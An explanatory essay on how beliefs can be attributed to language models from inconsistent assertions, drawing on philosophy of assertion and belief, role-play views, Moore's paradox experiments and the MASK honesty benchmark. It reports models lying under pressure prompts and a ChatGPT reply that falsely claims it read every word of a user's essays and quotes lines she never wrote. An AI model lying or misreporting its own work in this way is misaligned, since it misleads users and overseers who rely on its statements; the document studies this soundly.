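# Attributing Beliefs to Language Models from Their Assertions and Inconsistencies

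## What assertion, belief and coherence are

People work out what others believe mainly from what they say, and they now do the same with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. This is harder when the statements conflict. Suppose a user asks a model about the okapi, a forest animal of central Africa. The model answers that the okapi belongs to the giraffe family (p), and that if it does, it chews the cud (q). In a separate conversation, someone else asks the same model whether okapis chew the cud, and it answers that they do not. The model has said p, has said that p implies q, and has denied q. These statements cannot all be true, so it is unclear what the model believes about okapis.

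The model may believe all three things without having noticed that they are inconsistent. It may believe q, which follows from its other two statements, and have denied it by mistake. The two conversations may have had different speakers, each of them consistent, or there may be no believer at all. Choosing among these explanations requires some definitions from philosophy and a little knowledge of how a language model produces an answer.

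### Assertion and sincerity

To assert something is to claim that it is the case. Philosophers separate the content of an utterance (the proposition) from its force (what the speaker does with the proposition), since one speaker can doubt, wish for or ask about what another asserts. The distinction matters for conditionals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* gives the example "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street." Someone who asserts this asserts the whole conditional and leaves open whether she believes that it is raining. So the model is committed to p only because it also asserted p outright, not because it asserted that p implies q.

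Force is harder to define than content. Assertion is often defined as "presenting a proposition as true", but guesses and conjectures do that too. A puzzle that the philosopher G. E. Moore described in 1942 provides a mark of assertion that is more useful for studying beliefs. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" may well be true, since it often rains without the speaker knowing, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. The usual explanation, which *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) adopts, is that asserting p represents the speaker as believing p, and the second half of the sentence denies that belief. The oddness goes away when the speaker is not asserting. In one of the paper's examples, a pupil called Robin has to read out the line on her worksheet and add a comment of her own. She says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." This is fine, because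 reading a line aloud requires only that she say what is printed.

A speaker can represent themselves as believing something they don't believe. In *Lying and Insincerity*, Marsili gives the typical definition of a lie as an explicit assertion of something the speaker believes to be false. From here on, a sincere assertion is a statement that the speaker puts forward as true and believes. This excludes lies, recitations and lines spoken in a role.

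Some philosophers use "sincere" more strictly, to exclude any intent to mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief and Assertion* describes a speaker who correctly reports that a blue Lincoln Continental stood outside Mrs Jones's house last night, hoping that the hearer will draw a false conclusion from it. She is insincere in the strict sense but sincere on the definition adopted here, because she believes what she says. An interpreter who wants to know what she believes can still take her report about the car at face value.

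### Full belief and credence

*Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) defines belief as the attitude we have when we regard something as true. We can believe something without thinking about it at the time, and without the doubt that the word sometimes suggests in everyday English ("I believe it's on Tuesday"). Philosophers call this all-or-nothing attitude full belief to distinguish it from credence, or degree of belief, which runs from 0 (certainty that the proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true).

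Betting is one standard way to determine a person's credence. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), someone thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed. She should pay at most $0.75 for a bet that returns $1 if the restaurant is open and nothing otherwise, so her credence that it is open is 0.75.

Full belief seems to differ from high credence. A person with one ticket in a large fair lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 that she will lose and still regard the question as open, yet simply believe that her son is at school, with a credence well below 0.9999. If both attitudes are reasonable, full belief can't be defined as credence above some threshold. An interpreter should therefore distinguish a model that answers "No, okapis do not chew the cud" from one that answers "I am 80% sure that they do not". The flat denial is evidence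 of a full belief, if it is evidence of any belief, while the percentage is evidence of a credence.

### From what a speaker says to what a speaker believes

The step from speech to belief is so ordinary that it rarely gets stated. Kripke (1979), in *A Puzzle About Belief*, stated it and called it the disquotational principle: if a normal speaker of English, on reflection, sincerely assents to "p", then he believes that p. Kripke adds that a similar principle holds for assertion. (He also sets aside sentences with words like "you" or "here", whose reference shifts with the speaker.)

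A "normal" speaker uses the words in their standard meanings. "On reflection" rules out slips, such as assent to a sentence the speaker has misheard or muddled. "Sincerely" rules out lying, acting and irony. We take these conditions for granted with a human adult in ordinary conversation, but each is open to question for a language model, especially sincerity.

Most beliefs never get voiced, so the converse, that whoever believes p says so, is false. Anyone who believes that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on, but will say almost none of this. Other beliefs stay unspoken for good reason, as when a Muscovite in 1937 who thought Stalin's purges wrong kept quiet. Under Kripke's strengthened principle, a normal speaker who is not reticent believes that p exactly when he is disposed to assent to "p" sincerely and on reflection, whether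 or not he ever does so. This allows for the planet beliefs, because the speaker would assent to them if someone asked. The principle does not apply to the Muscovite, because he is reticent.

Much of the difficulty with language models comes from confusing two sets of propositions. The asserted set contains the propositions a speaker has directly asserted. The belief set contains all the propositions an interpreter attributes to the speaker as beliefs, whether or not the speaker asserted them. Under the disquotational principle, the interpreter adds the speaker's sincere assertions to the belief set. To decide what else to add, the interpreter needs further rules, called an inference standard.

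In the okapi case, pooling the two conversations gives an asserted set of p, "if p then q" and not-q. The three together are contradictory, but no two of them contradict each other. Kripke's principle allows all three into the belief set. He does say that a speaker with a modicum of logicality will not, after reflection, believe both a proposition and its plain negation, but he allows that the same speaker may hold beliefs that *jointly* entail a contradiction. The belief set contains an open contradiction, q and not-q, only once the interpreter adds q because it follows from p and "if p then q".

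Kripke's own puzzle shows that even the simple principle can lead to a conflict when the speaker has made no logical mistake. Pierre, who speaks only French, hears good things about London and says "Londres est jolie". Later he moves to an ugly part of the city, picks up English from his neighbours and says "London is not pretty", without realising that Londres and London are the same place. In the lecture notes *Propositional Attitudes*, Holton (2005) compares what the two versions of the principle yield once we translate the French. On the simple version, Pierre believes that London is pretty and also believes that it is not pretty, which is a conflict in Pierre's beliefs. On the strengthened version, Pierre believes that London is pretty and does *not* believe that London is pretty, which is a contradiction in the interpreter's own account.

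When a model says yes to a claim in one conversation and no in another, it is risky to infer from the no that the model doesn't believe the claim.

### Two ways of being incoherent

"Coherence" means one thing for full beliefs and another for credences. Full beliefs are coherent when they are logically consistent, that is, when they could all be true together. These two could not:

- Every bridge in the town is open.
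- The north bridge, which is in the town, is closed.

Credences are coherent when they obey the axioms of probability: no credence is below 0, a certain truth gets 1, and the credence that one or other of two mutually exclusive propositions is true equals the sum of the credences in each. It follows that the credences in a proposition and its negation must add up to 1. These do not:

- Credence that it will rain tomorrow: 0.7.
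- Credence that it will not rain tomorrow: 0.5.

A speaker with the rain credences need not have asserted anything inconsistent, or indeed anything at all about whether it will rain. The defect is in the numbers. (Later sections take up the standard argument that it is a defect, which uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses the speaker money whatever happens.)

A speaker's assertions can also be inconsistent when her credences are coherent. Suppose that "p implies q" in the okapi example means "either p is false or q is true", and that a speaker thinks three possibilities equally likely: p and q are both true, p is true and q is false, or both are false. The statements p, "p implies q" and not-q are each true in two of the three possibilities, so her credence in each is 2/3, and these credences are coherent. If 2/3 is enough for her to assert a statement, she will assert all three when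 asked about them one at a time, even though they are logically inconsistent. Inconsistency among flat assertions is therefore weak evidence that the credences behind them are incoherent.

### Patterns of behaviour or inner states

Interpretationism is the view that a system, such as a language model, has certain beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well, whatever the system is like inside.

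Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson are its best-known defenders. Dennett's version starts from prediction. If a woman boards up her windows, stocks up on food and makes certain phone calls, her actions form an intelligible pattern once we suppose she believes a hurricane may be coming. For Dennett, having the belief just is being well described by such a pattern. Both philosophers accept that two incompatible interpretations can fit the behaviour equally well, and that there may then be no fact about which is correct. This possibility bears on the okapi case.

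However, good fit cannot be the only test, because sufficiently bizarre beliefs will rationalise any behaviour, as the machine-learning researcher Wilder points out in a blog post on the psychology of language models. For example, one could credit the model with the belief that okapis chew the cud except when strangers ask about it. To exclude such attributions, the interpreter needs a normative standard, some account of what a reasonable system would believe in the circumstances. The most famous candidate is Davidson's principle of charity, the rule that an interpreter should attribute largely true and coherent beliefs.

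The main rival to interpretationism is representationalism, which holds that a belief is a particular internal state. To believe p, the believer must store a representation of p that functions as a belief, for instance by being available for inference and guiding action. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, illustrate the difference with a user who gives a model some personal information, which the model uses later in the conversation. An interpretationist might attribute a belief to the model on that evidence. A representationalist may agree, but will also want to look for an internal representation with that content that plays a part in the model's processing.

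The disagreement decides what counts as evidence. Answers and choices are the whole story for an interpretationist, whereas for a representationalist they are symptoms, and a look inside the model could overrule them. Yet the representationalist does not escape questions of coherence by looking inside. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* lists four conditions that an internal representation in a language model must meet to count as a belief, and fitting together with the model's other representations is one of them. (The others are accuracy, occurrence across different subjects, and use in producing output.)

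### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model is a large collection of numbers, called weights, whose values are set during training. Given some text, the model uses its weights to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). This text, called the context, includes the user's question, everything earlier in the conversation, and any standing instructions from the company running the service, known as a system prompt. To write an answer, the software picks one token using these probabilities, adds it to the context, and repeats the process.

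The software usually picks tokens randomly, and this alone can produce conflicting answers. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At temperature 1, the software samples from the model's probabilities unchanged. At temperature T, it first raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose that after "Do okapis chew the cud?" a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7 and "No" 0.3. At temperature 1, about three answers in ten will start with "No". At temperature 0.5, the share falls to about 15%, and it approaches zero as the temperature does. Each token becomes part of the context for the next, so a chance "No" also affects what follows, and the model may go on to give reasons for it.

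Context affects a model's output even without randomness, because a different wording, an earlier remark or another system prompt changes the input and with it the probabilities. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) claims that models' beliefs depend far more on context than those of humans or animals, in part because models readily treat the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

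Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning becomes context for the answer. Zheng and colleagues asked twelve models, with reasoning on and with it off, whether Moore-style sentences built from 200 propositions made sense. Reasoning made the models in every family less willing to accept the sentences, though by very different amounts. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) let models reason for a while, started separate continuations from the same point and compared the beliefs they could infer from each. They concluded that a model's beliefs change meaningfully as it deliberates. An answer given after reasoning may therefore differ from one given before it because the model's beliefs have changed, as a person's can on second thought, and the interpreter has to decide which answer counts as the one given "on reflection".

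Lastly, a model can answer in different voices. After its initial training, it continues any kind of text in any kind of voice. Developers then train it further (post-training) so that by default it writes as a helpful assistant with a fairly stable character, but the other voices remain available. According to the "Persona Selection Model", which *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) attributes to Marks and colleagues, a model constantly selects the persona that best suits the context, and it learned to do this by predicting text from many different writers. For example, a prompt that reads like the start of a story may lead the model to write as a character who is wrong about okapis.

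This makes it less obvious that the okapi statements all come from one speaker. The same weights produced both conversations, but neither conversation is in the other's context. Beckmann and Butlin distinguish the model from the instance, which is the model running in one conversation. They report that several philosophers refuse to treat the model as the believer because its behaviour varies too much between contexts. If the speaker is the instance, then one instance asserted p and "if p then q", another asserted not-q, and neither contradicted itself. If the speaker is the model, it made all three statements, and they are inconsistent. An interpreter can test whether a single instance is inconsistent by asking whether okapis chew the cud in the conversation where the model has already placed the okapi among the giraffes. If the answer is still no, one instance has made all three statements.

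## Whether a language model can assert something sincerely

Saying that one instance has made three statements about okapis assumes that language models can make statements, which some philosophers deny. If those philosophers are right, the model's asserted set is empty, and the conflict between its answers has no bearing on what it believes. If models assert things but never believe them, the interpreter has an asserted set but no reason to add any of it to the belief set.

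### Belief, intention and quasi-assertion

According to a common argument, chatbots cannot assert anything sincerely because a sincere speaker must believe what they assert and intend to communicate it, and chatbots have neither beliefs nor intentions. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, state roughly this argument before arguing that chatbots cannot apologise either.

A lack of belief doesn't by itself rule out assertion, because liars assert things they don't believe. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, address this by requiring that a speaker at least be able to believe or disbelieve what she says. They also require intentions, which they illustrate with ants that happen to spell out "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" in the sand. The ants assert nothing because they don't intend to produce speech.

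Williams and Bayne also discuss an objection from Butlin and Viebahn. People who assert falsehoods lose credibility, which is bad for them. Users can also track how reliable a chatbot is, and training on human ratings makes its output sensitive to what people find credible. But losing credibility can't be bad for something that has no interests. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer that recalibrates itself once enough users have pressed a button to report errors. It responds to criticism, but it hardly seems to be asserting anything.

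Williams and Bayne reply that most of the capacities behind assertion come in degrees. A toddler who hears "What did you do today?" may answer "Zoo!" She only partly understands her words and knows little about what her listener thinks, but she is doing something close to what her older brother does when he says that he went to the zoo. Williams and Bayne call this proto-assertion and think that chatbots do it too. Their best evidence on belief comes from an experiment by Marks and Tegmark, who found directions in the internal activity of two Llama models that tracked whether an input was true. When they shifted the activity along those directions, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. Williams and Bayne infer that the models have states that are at least somewhat belief-like, though they doubt that chatbots have fully fledged beliefs. The evidence for intentions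 is weaker and consists mainly of internal states that set off a task, such as translating a text into Spanish.

This shows that models don't obviously lack everything assertion requires. It helps an interpreter less, because they need to know whether a particular answer came from a belief-like state, not just that the model has such states.

A defender of machine assertion could instead concede that models have no beliefs or intentions and deny that it matters. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, sets out this reply to reject it. Travellers can learn something from an airport announcement whether an employee or a computer makes it, and they seem to learn it in the same way. On this view, it matters only that some information state reliably causes the sentence. Anyone who wants to keep the word "assertion" for people can call the computer's announcement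 a quasi-assertion.

Almotahari objects that a chatbot's output is neither cooperative speech nor assertion. He argues that people normally pass on knowledge by cooperating, which involves respect for what the listener is trying to find out. In a joint project, he says, we owe respect to anyone who shows it to us. We owe chatbots no such respect, so they cannot be showing it to us. The most doubtful step is the claim that we owe respect in return. Almotahari defines respect as a disposition to give the listener's goal its proper weight and act accordingly. A critic could grant that a well-trained assistant has some such disposition but deny that this alone gives it any moral standing.

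Even if the quasi-assertion reply succeeds, it is of little use for reconstructing beliefs, because a quasi-assertion need not express one. The reply suits the traveller, who wants to know about a flight and doesn't care what the loudspeaker believes, but the interpreter wants to know what the model believes.

In 2021, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever suggested that theories of assertion are too closely tied to human communication, and predicted that a more abstract theory would allow for assertion by machines. Williams and Bayne object that Cappelen and Dever neither develop such a theory nor show that it is better than the existing ones. In more recent work, Cappelen and Dever start from a user who asks Claude for the capital of Spain and gets "Madrid is the capital of Spain". The sentence seems to have its ordinary meaning, but influential theories imply that it can't, because they require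 a speaker with communicative intentions. Cappelen and Dever conclude that the theories must change.

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, agree about the sentence but see no need for a revolution. They think social conventions give words their meaning, so a sentence can be meaningful without any particular state of mind behind it. In one of their examples, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT whether it was really reading the essays she had sent. It replied, "I am actually reading them—every word", and quoted lines she had never written. We can call the reply false because it means what it appears to mean. Whether it was a lie depends on what ChatGPT believed, if anything, and we can't determine that from the meaning of the words.

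### Meaning without a speaker

If output can be meaningful without a mind behind it, perhaps models only pass on what other people have said. Lederman and Mahowald's *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* develops this idea as "bibliotechnism", the view that a language model is a cultural technology, like a library or a photocopier, and has no beliefs, desires or intentions. A photocopy of "Shakespeare was born in 1564" has derivative meaning. It refers to Shakespeare because a chain of causes leads back to an author who was writing about him.

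Unlike photocopiers, language models also produce sentences that nobody has written before, but Lederman and Mahowald think the view can account for this. A program that picked words at random from a pile of books might, by chance, produce a sentence about Shakespeare. Each word would have its meaning, but the sentence as a whole would have no more meaning than one the wind had blown in the sand. Modern models, by contrast, produce intelligible text because people trained them on intelligible text, and would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. Their sentences can therefore inherit both the meanings of the words and what makes the words a meaningful sentence.

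The library view removes the problem in the okapi case. A library with two books whose claims about okapis conflict has not contradicted itself, and nobody would try to work out what the library believes.

Lederman and Mahowald argue that new names pose a difficulty for the view. They asked GPT-4 to pick a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person and relate some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who had a role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. This is plausibly Robespierre. But if GPT-4 did the task properly, no text in its training data uses "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre, so the name can't have inherited its reference from that data. In a stronger version of the case, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters and names its parts, which did not exist until the model drew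 them.

Could the reference come from some other human being? Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- **The people who rated the model's answers in training.** Models without such training also seem able to do the task.
- **The model's creators.** They may have built it for some other purpose, such as measuring how probable sentences are.
- **The user who wrote the prompt.** A random process could generate the same prompt, and the name would still seem to refer.
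- **The reader.** This is the most promising candidate, but it threatens to give meaning to too much. If frogs evolved a croak that sounded like "rain" and came only before rain, readers of the weather could learn from it, yet the croak would not be an English word.

A simpler explanation is that the model intended the name to refer to Robespierre. Interpretationists can accept this. Lederman and Mahowald say that attributing beliefs, desires and intentions explains behaviour well if the resulting predictions are accurate, cover a wide range of circumstances and are easy to derive. They argue that models already meet these criteria well enough for an interpretationist to argue that they have such states, despite their inconsistencies. Human beings also make speech errors and still have beliefs. The argument depends on interpretationism, which is controversial. It also supports attributing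 intentions better than it supports attributing sincerity, since a model could intend "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre and say false things about him that it did not believe.

### A circle, and how to break it

An interpreter can add an assertion to the speaker's belief set only if it is sincere. But it is sincere only if the speaker believes it, and the speaker's beliefs are what the interpreter is trying to find out.

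People face the same circularity when interpreting each other, and they resolve it by forming hypotheses about beliefs and motives together. An interpreter can then test for sincerity by removing the speaker's reasons to be insincere. Suppose that in the second okapi conversation the user had first remarked that okapis surely don't chew the cud. The model may have denied that they do because it believes they don't, or it may have gone along with the user despite believing they do. Removing the remark should remove the denial if the remark caused it, but not if the denial reflects a settled belief.

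The test is not conclusive, because the user's remark might have persuaded the model. In that case, the model's belief changed along with its answer, and it was sincere both times. To reduce this risk, the interpreter should choose pressures that give the model a reason to *say* that p but no evidence that p is true. An offer of money would work, but an expert's confident statement would not. The interpreter can also look for evidence other than assertions, such as the model's choices or its internal representations, which later sections cover.

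### Lines in a role

All this assumes a speaker with a stable set of beliefs, which Murray Shanahan and his co-authors doubt in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023). They describe a chatbot as playing a role, which lets us talk about the character's beliefs and goals without mistaking the chatbot for a human being. They add that the chatbot does not commit to one role in advance, and so is more like an improviser than an actor with a script. At any point, many characters fit the conversation so far, and the model maintains a distribution over them that it refines as the conversation continues.

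On a strict reading of the role-play view, a language model can't assert anything sincerely, because lines spoken in a role aren't sincere assertions. An actor who announces on stage that the king is dead neither informs nor deceives the audience. But characters can be honest or dishonest within the play, so an interpreter can still ask whether the assistant character believes what it says. These beliefs would belong to the character, so the interpreter has to watch for changes of character. If many characters fit a short prompt, asking the same question twice may produce different answers from two of them, and both could be sincere. An answer late in a long conversation should be a better guide to one character's beliefs, since fewer characters will fit by then.

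The comparison with actors also has a limit. An actor's lines are only a performance because she has beliefs of her own offstage, and it is unclear whether a language model has anything comparable. If it doesn't, the assistant may be the best candidate for a believer, even though it began as a character.

### What models know about assertion

Researchers can test whether models grasp the connection between asserting something and believing it. Zheng and colleagues did this in an experiment on Moore's paradox, reported in October 2026, which they describe as the first such experiment on language models. They tested eleven open-weight models from three families (Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4) and Claude Haiku 5.5. They compared each of the 200 Moorean sentences with an ordinary sentence that ended "but that's okay" and a contradiction that ended "but it isn't". The models judged each sentence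 as a sincere statement by someone called Robin.

Overall, the models accepted the ordinary sentences most often, the Moorean sentences less often, and the contradictions least often, which is also how people rank them. No model family accepted the Moorean sentence more often when its second half was reworded or other material was put between the halves, so the models were not just reacting to a familiar string of words.

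The researchers then moved the same sentences to the classroom, where Robin reads from her worksheet. One control, the ordinary sentence, shows whether the classroom setting makes *any* sentence more acceptable. The other, "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", shows whether the setting makes Moorean sentences more acceptable even when Robin isn't reading them, since no part of it is on the worksheet. The table gives the average change in acceptance, in percentage points.

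| Sentence | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Moorean, first half read aloud | +53 | +40 |
| Ordinary | +6 | +15 |
| Moorean, not read aloud | −4 | +10 |

Most of the effect therefore comes from the reading. The models treat a sentence differently when the speaker is not vouching for it, which shows some competence with assertion.

The second half of the study examined how models reach these judgements. Zheng and colleagues described 12 situations that Robin might be in, which differed in her evidence, her beliefs and what she was doing with the words. To elicit a model's "speaker", they gave it a situation and had it rate how likely Robin was to say each of four sentences. To elicit its "listener", they gave it a sentence and had it rate the situations. If a model interprets Robin by working out what a speaker would say, its listener should attribute the Moorean sentence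 only to situations in which its speaker would use it.

Most models did not interpret sentences consistently with how they would use them. In one example, Robin has good engineering evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but does not believe that it is. As speakers, most models had her say that it isn't safe, in line with a rule that one should assert only what one believes. They ruled out the Moorean sentence "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe that". Yet as listeners, many of the same models took that sentence to come from exactly this situation. Among the situations in which a model would not use the Moorean sentence as a speaker, it accepted between 2% and 34% as a listener's interpretation of that sentence, depending on the model family. With reasoning on, the range rose to between 27% and 58%. Only three models gave matching answers as speaker and listener in every situation without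 reasoning, and only one did with it.

The reasoning texts suggest why, since the Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of theirs. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and apply it as a rule they recall. They caution that a model's written reasoning need not match the computation behind its answer, and that larger proprietary models might behave differently.

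This doesn't settle whether the models are sincere, because every question was about Robin. A model can know that asserting p represents the speaker as believing p and still assert things it doesn't believe, as any competent liar does. Sincerity also doesn't require that knowledge, since a toddler can mean what she says long before she could pass a test on Moore's paradox.

### Statements under pressure

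To test a model's own sincerity, researchers need to measure what it believes separately from what it says when it has a reason to say something else. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, attempt this with 1,500 examples, each built around a proposition with a known answer. One such proposition is that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. (It was 11.4%.) The test then has three steps:

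1. The model receives a "pressure prompt", a realistic situation that gives it an incentive to say something false. In separate conversations it gets neutral questions about the same proposition. The researchers ask directly three times, and for yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions.
2. Another language model reads the answers and records what each one commits the model to. A remark such as "some people say" counts as no commitment.
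3. A program compares the results. If the statement under pressure differs from the belief, the model has lied. If the belief differs from the truth, the model is inaccurate.

A model that sincerely believes something false thus counts as honest but inaccurate, whereas many earlier tests of "honesty" would have marked it wrong. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

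In the main results, Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Every model was explicitly honest in fewer than half of the examples, because models also evaded the question or had no consistent belief. When the researchers ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a model as lying if it lied even once, GPT-4o's figure rose to 63.0%. One honest answer is therefore weak evidence that a model will be honest on the next attempt. These scores cover models released up to early 2025, so they do not show how often today's assistants lie.

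MASK avoids the circularity by assuming that a model is sincere when it has no evident reason not to be. It excludes prompts that claim new evidence for the false answer, since these might change the model's belief. But an answer to a neutral question is still an assertion, and if training had taught a model to give the same false answer in every setting, MASK would record that answer as its belief. The neutral questions also come with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", so a defender of the role-play view would say that the answers reveal what the assistant character believes.

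Ren and colleagues checked some of their results by asking GPT-4o, in a follow-up meant to take it out of its persona, whether its statement under pressure had been true. Its self-reports matched the benchmark's classification in 83.6% of cases. This is some evidence that the benchmark detects a real difference between the two kinds of answer, although self-reports have their own problems.

It is harder to say whose statements these are. Some pressure prompts lead the model to mislead its user directly. Others ask for text, such as a press statement, that somebody could use to deceive an outside audience. A press officer who drafts a false statement for a minister may well be complicit in a lie, but the minister is the one who asserts it. The benchmark builds the intent to mislead into its examples and does not check for it in each answer. An interpreter who wants only the model's own assertions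 should give more weight to cases where the model misleads its user.

If the neutral answers conflict with each other, or the model doesn't know the answer, MASK records "no belief" and does not count the example as a lie. This is sensible, since the statement has no definite belief to contradict. It also lowers the lie rates of small models, whose answers conflict more often. Llama 3.2 1B lied in only 13.1% of cases, but it was also accurate in only 23.0%. When Ren and colleagues left out the examples without a belief, the link between computing power and dishonesty weakened but did not disappear.

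If the model says in some neutral conversations that okapis chew the cud and in others that they don't, MASK's rule is to attribute no belief to the model on this question. Someone who took each answer as sincere would attribute two conflicting beliefs to it, as with Kripke's Pierre.

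## What inference standard an interpreter must assume

Two interpreters with different inference standards can read the same conflicting answers about okapis and disagree about whether the model has no belief or two conflicting ones. More transcripts may not end the disagreement, because statements alone don't determine how they should be interpreted.

### Why the statements can't decide

A model that writes "The okapi belongs to the giraffe family" may believe that. But it may believe that the okapi is a kind of horse and want to mislead zoologists, or it may use "okapi" to mean giraffe. Further statements will make some of these interpretations awkward, but an interpreter can usually keep any one of them by revising what else they take the model to believe, want or mean.

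Davidson thought that we face this problem even with our neighbours. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains that he took the sentences a speaker holds true to depend on two unknowns, what her words mean and what she believes. An interpreter can work out one only by assuming something about the other.

Lewis (1974), in *Radical interpretation*, posed a more extreme version, in which we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and must derive from these his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his sentences. *Radical Misinterpretation*, Elliott's defence of Lewis, explains that the content of Karl's attitudes is badly underdetermined if they only have to fit his behaviour, so Lewis added limits on what a person can intelligibly believe or want. He excluded, for example, the desire for a long life unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case for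 a life lasting an even number of weeks. Someone born on a Tuesday would behave the same way with this desire as with an ordinary wish for a long life, so we reject it because it is a strange thing to want.

An interpreter who attributes to a model only what it has said still assumes that its words have their usual meanings and that it was sincere. She also assumes an inference standard, on which nobody believes anything they haven't said. This standard is wrong for people, who believe that there are fewer than ten planets without ever having said so.

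### Charity and humanity

Neil Wilson, who named the principle of charity in the late 1950s, asked how to tell whom a speaker means by a name. In his example, a speaker called Charles says, among other things, that Caesar conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon and married Boadicea. Wilson advises choosing the person who makes the largest number of Charles's statements true. That person is Julius Caesar, even though he did not marry Boadicea.

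Davidson extended charity from names to everything a speaker says and thinks. His interpreter assumes that the speaker reasons in accordance with logic (coherence) and believes roughly what the interpreter would believe in the same position (correspondence). He regarded coherence as a condition for interpretation, not as a kindness or a guess about the speaker's intelligence, because there is nothing to interpret if an interpreter can't find enough consistency in someone's behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein similarly make coherence a condition for treating a model's internal states as beliefs. Interpreters should look for the most coherent account of the speaker's beliefs, and should attribute a false belief when the speaker's history makes one likely. Davidson sometimes told them to maximise agreement with the speaker, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls misleading.

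Lewis wanted the interpretation of Karl that best satisfies several principles together. Under his principle of charity, Karl believes what he ought to believe by our lights. In the better version of this principle, the method of learning from experience that would lead us from our evidence to our beliefs would also lead Karl from his evidence to his, so Karl gets the errors we would have made in his place. The crude version gives Karl our own beliefs. Lewis also required that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. The principle closest to Kripke's disquotational principle is that we can read Karl's beliefs off what he is disposed to say, unless he has some special reason for deception or secrecy. Lewis thought that ordinary people are rational enough to make sense, with plenty of room for error, and Elliott warns against reading him as demanding perfect rationality.

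In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes interpretation as a way to predict behavior. The interpreter treats the system as a rational agent and works out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose. She then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. She starts by assuming perfect rationality, meaning that the system believes everything its beliefs imply, and weakens that assumption where the case requires. She need not list the infinitely many implications, since only a few will matter to the prediction.

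The philosopher Richard Grandy objected that maximising truth can produce the wrong interpretation. In an example from *Reference, meaning, and belief* (1973), Paul arrives at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The man in front of him is drinking water from a martini glass and is not a philosopher. The only man with a real martini is a philosopher, but he is out in the garden, where Paul can't see him. Interpreting Paul's remark as being about the man in the garden would make it true, but Paul obviously has a false belief about the man in front of him. Under Grandy's principle of humanity, an interpreter should attribute beliefs and desires that relate to each other and to the world much as her own do. Teaching notes from Lander University describe this principle as maximising intelligibility, whereas Davidson's maximises truth.

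In the okapi case, an interpreter who counts truths will be inclined to discount the model's denial that okapis chew the cud, because they do. An interpreter who follows Grandy will ask whether the mistake makes sense. It might, since the okapi has striped legs like a zebra's and zebras don't chew the cud. She may then attribute the false belief to the model.

The principle of humanity is harder to apply to a model than to Paul. We know what it is like to glance at a martini glass, but not what we would believe if we had read a large part of the internet and never seen an animal. Lewis's theory has a related difficulty because, as Elliott points out, Lewis identifies a person's mental states partly by their usual causes and effects in others of his kind. Karl's kind is human beings, but a language model's could be other instances of the same model, other models from the same developer, or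 language models in general.

### Extending one small asserted set

These principles lead an interpreter to expect a speaker who reasons, but not to expect any particular amount of reasoning. To see how much this matters, suppose a model asserts three things in one conversation:

- The okapi belongs to the giraffe family (p).
- If it does, it chews the cud (if p then q).
- A breeding programme has 97 okapis.

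It follows in one easy step that okapis chew the cud (q). It also follows that the keepers can't divide the animals into several equal herds of more than one animal each, because 97 is prime. The speaker has said neither of these things.

The most generous standard is full deductive closure, which attributes to a speaker everything that follows from her assertions. It comes from the logic of belief that Jaakko Hintikka developed in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) and that others later recast in terms of possible worlds. In the possible-worlds version, a person believes whatever is true in every world compatible with her beliefs. If she believes p and "if p then q", she also believes q, that okapis chew the cud, because q is true in every world where the other two are. Mathematical truths, such as that 97 is prime, hold in every possible world, so she believes all of them too. Logicians call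 this the problem of logical omniscience. The result is even worse if she also asserts not-q. No possible world is then compatible with everything she believes, so every proposition is trivially true in all compatible worlds, and she believes every proposition, including that okapis lay eggs.

Christopher Cherniak argued in *Minimal Rationality* (1986) that nothing could meet this standard. To test a set of 138 independent beliefs for consistency with a truth table, a reasoner would have to check 2¹³⁸ rows, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹. Cherniak calculated that a computer checking each row in the time light takes to cross a proton would not finish in 20 billion years. He proposed instead that a believer must make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences that seem appropriate to her, and must sometimes remove inconsistencies. A speaker who never drew conclusions like q would fail this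 test, but one who had never thought about herds of equal size would pass it. Cherniak's standard is realistic but imprecise, because it does not specify which inferences a believer must make.

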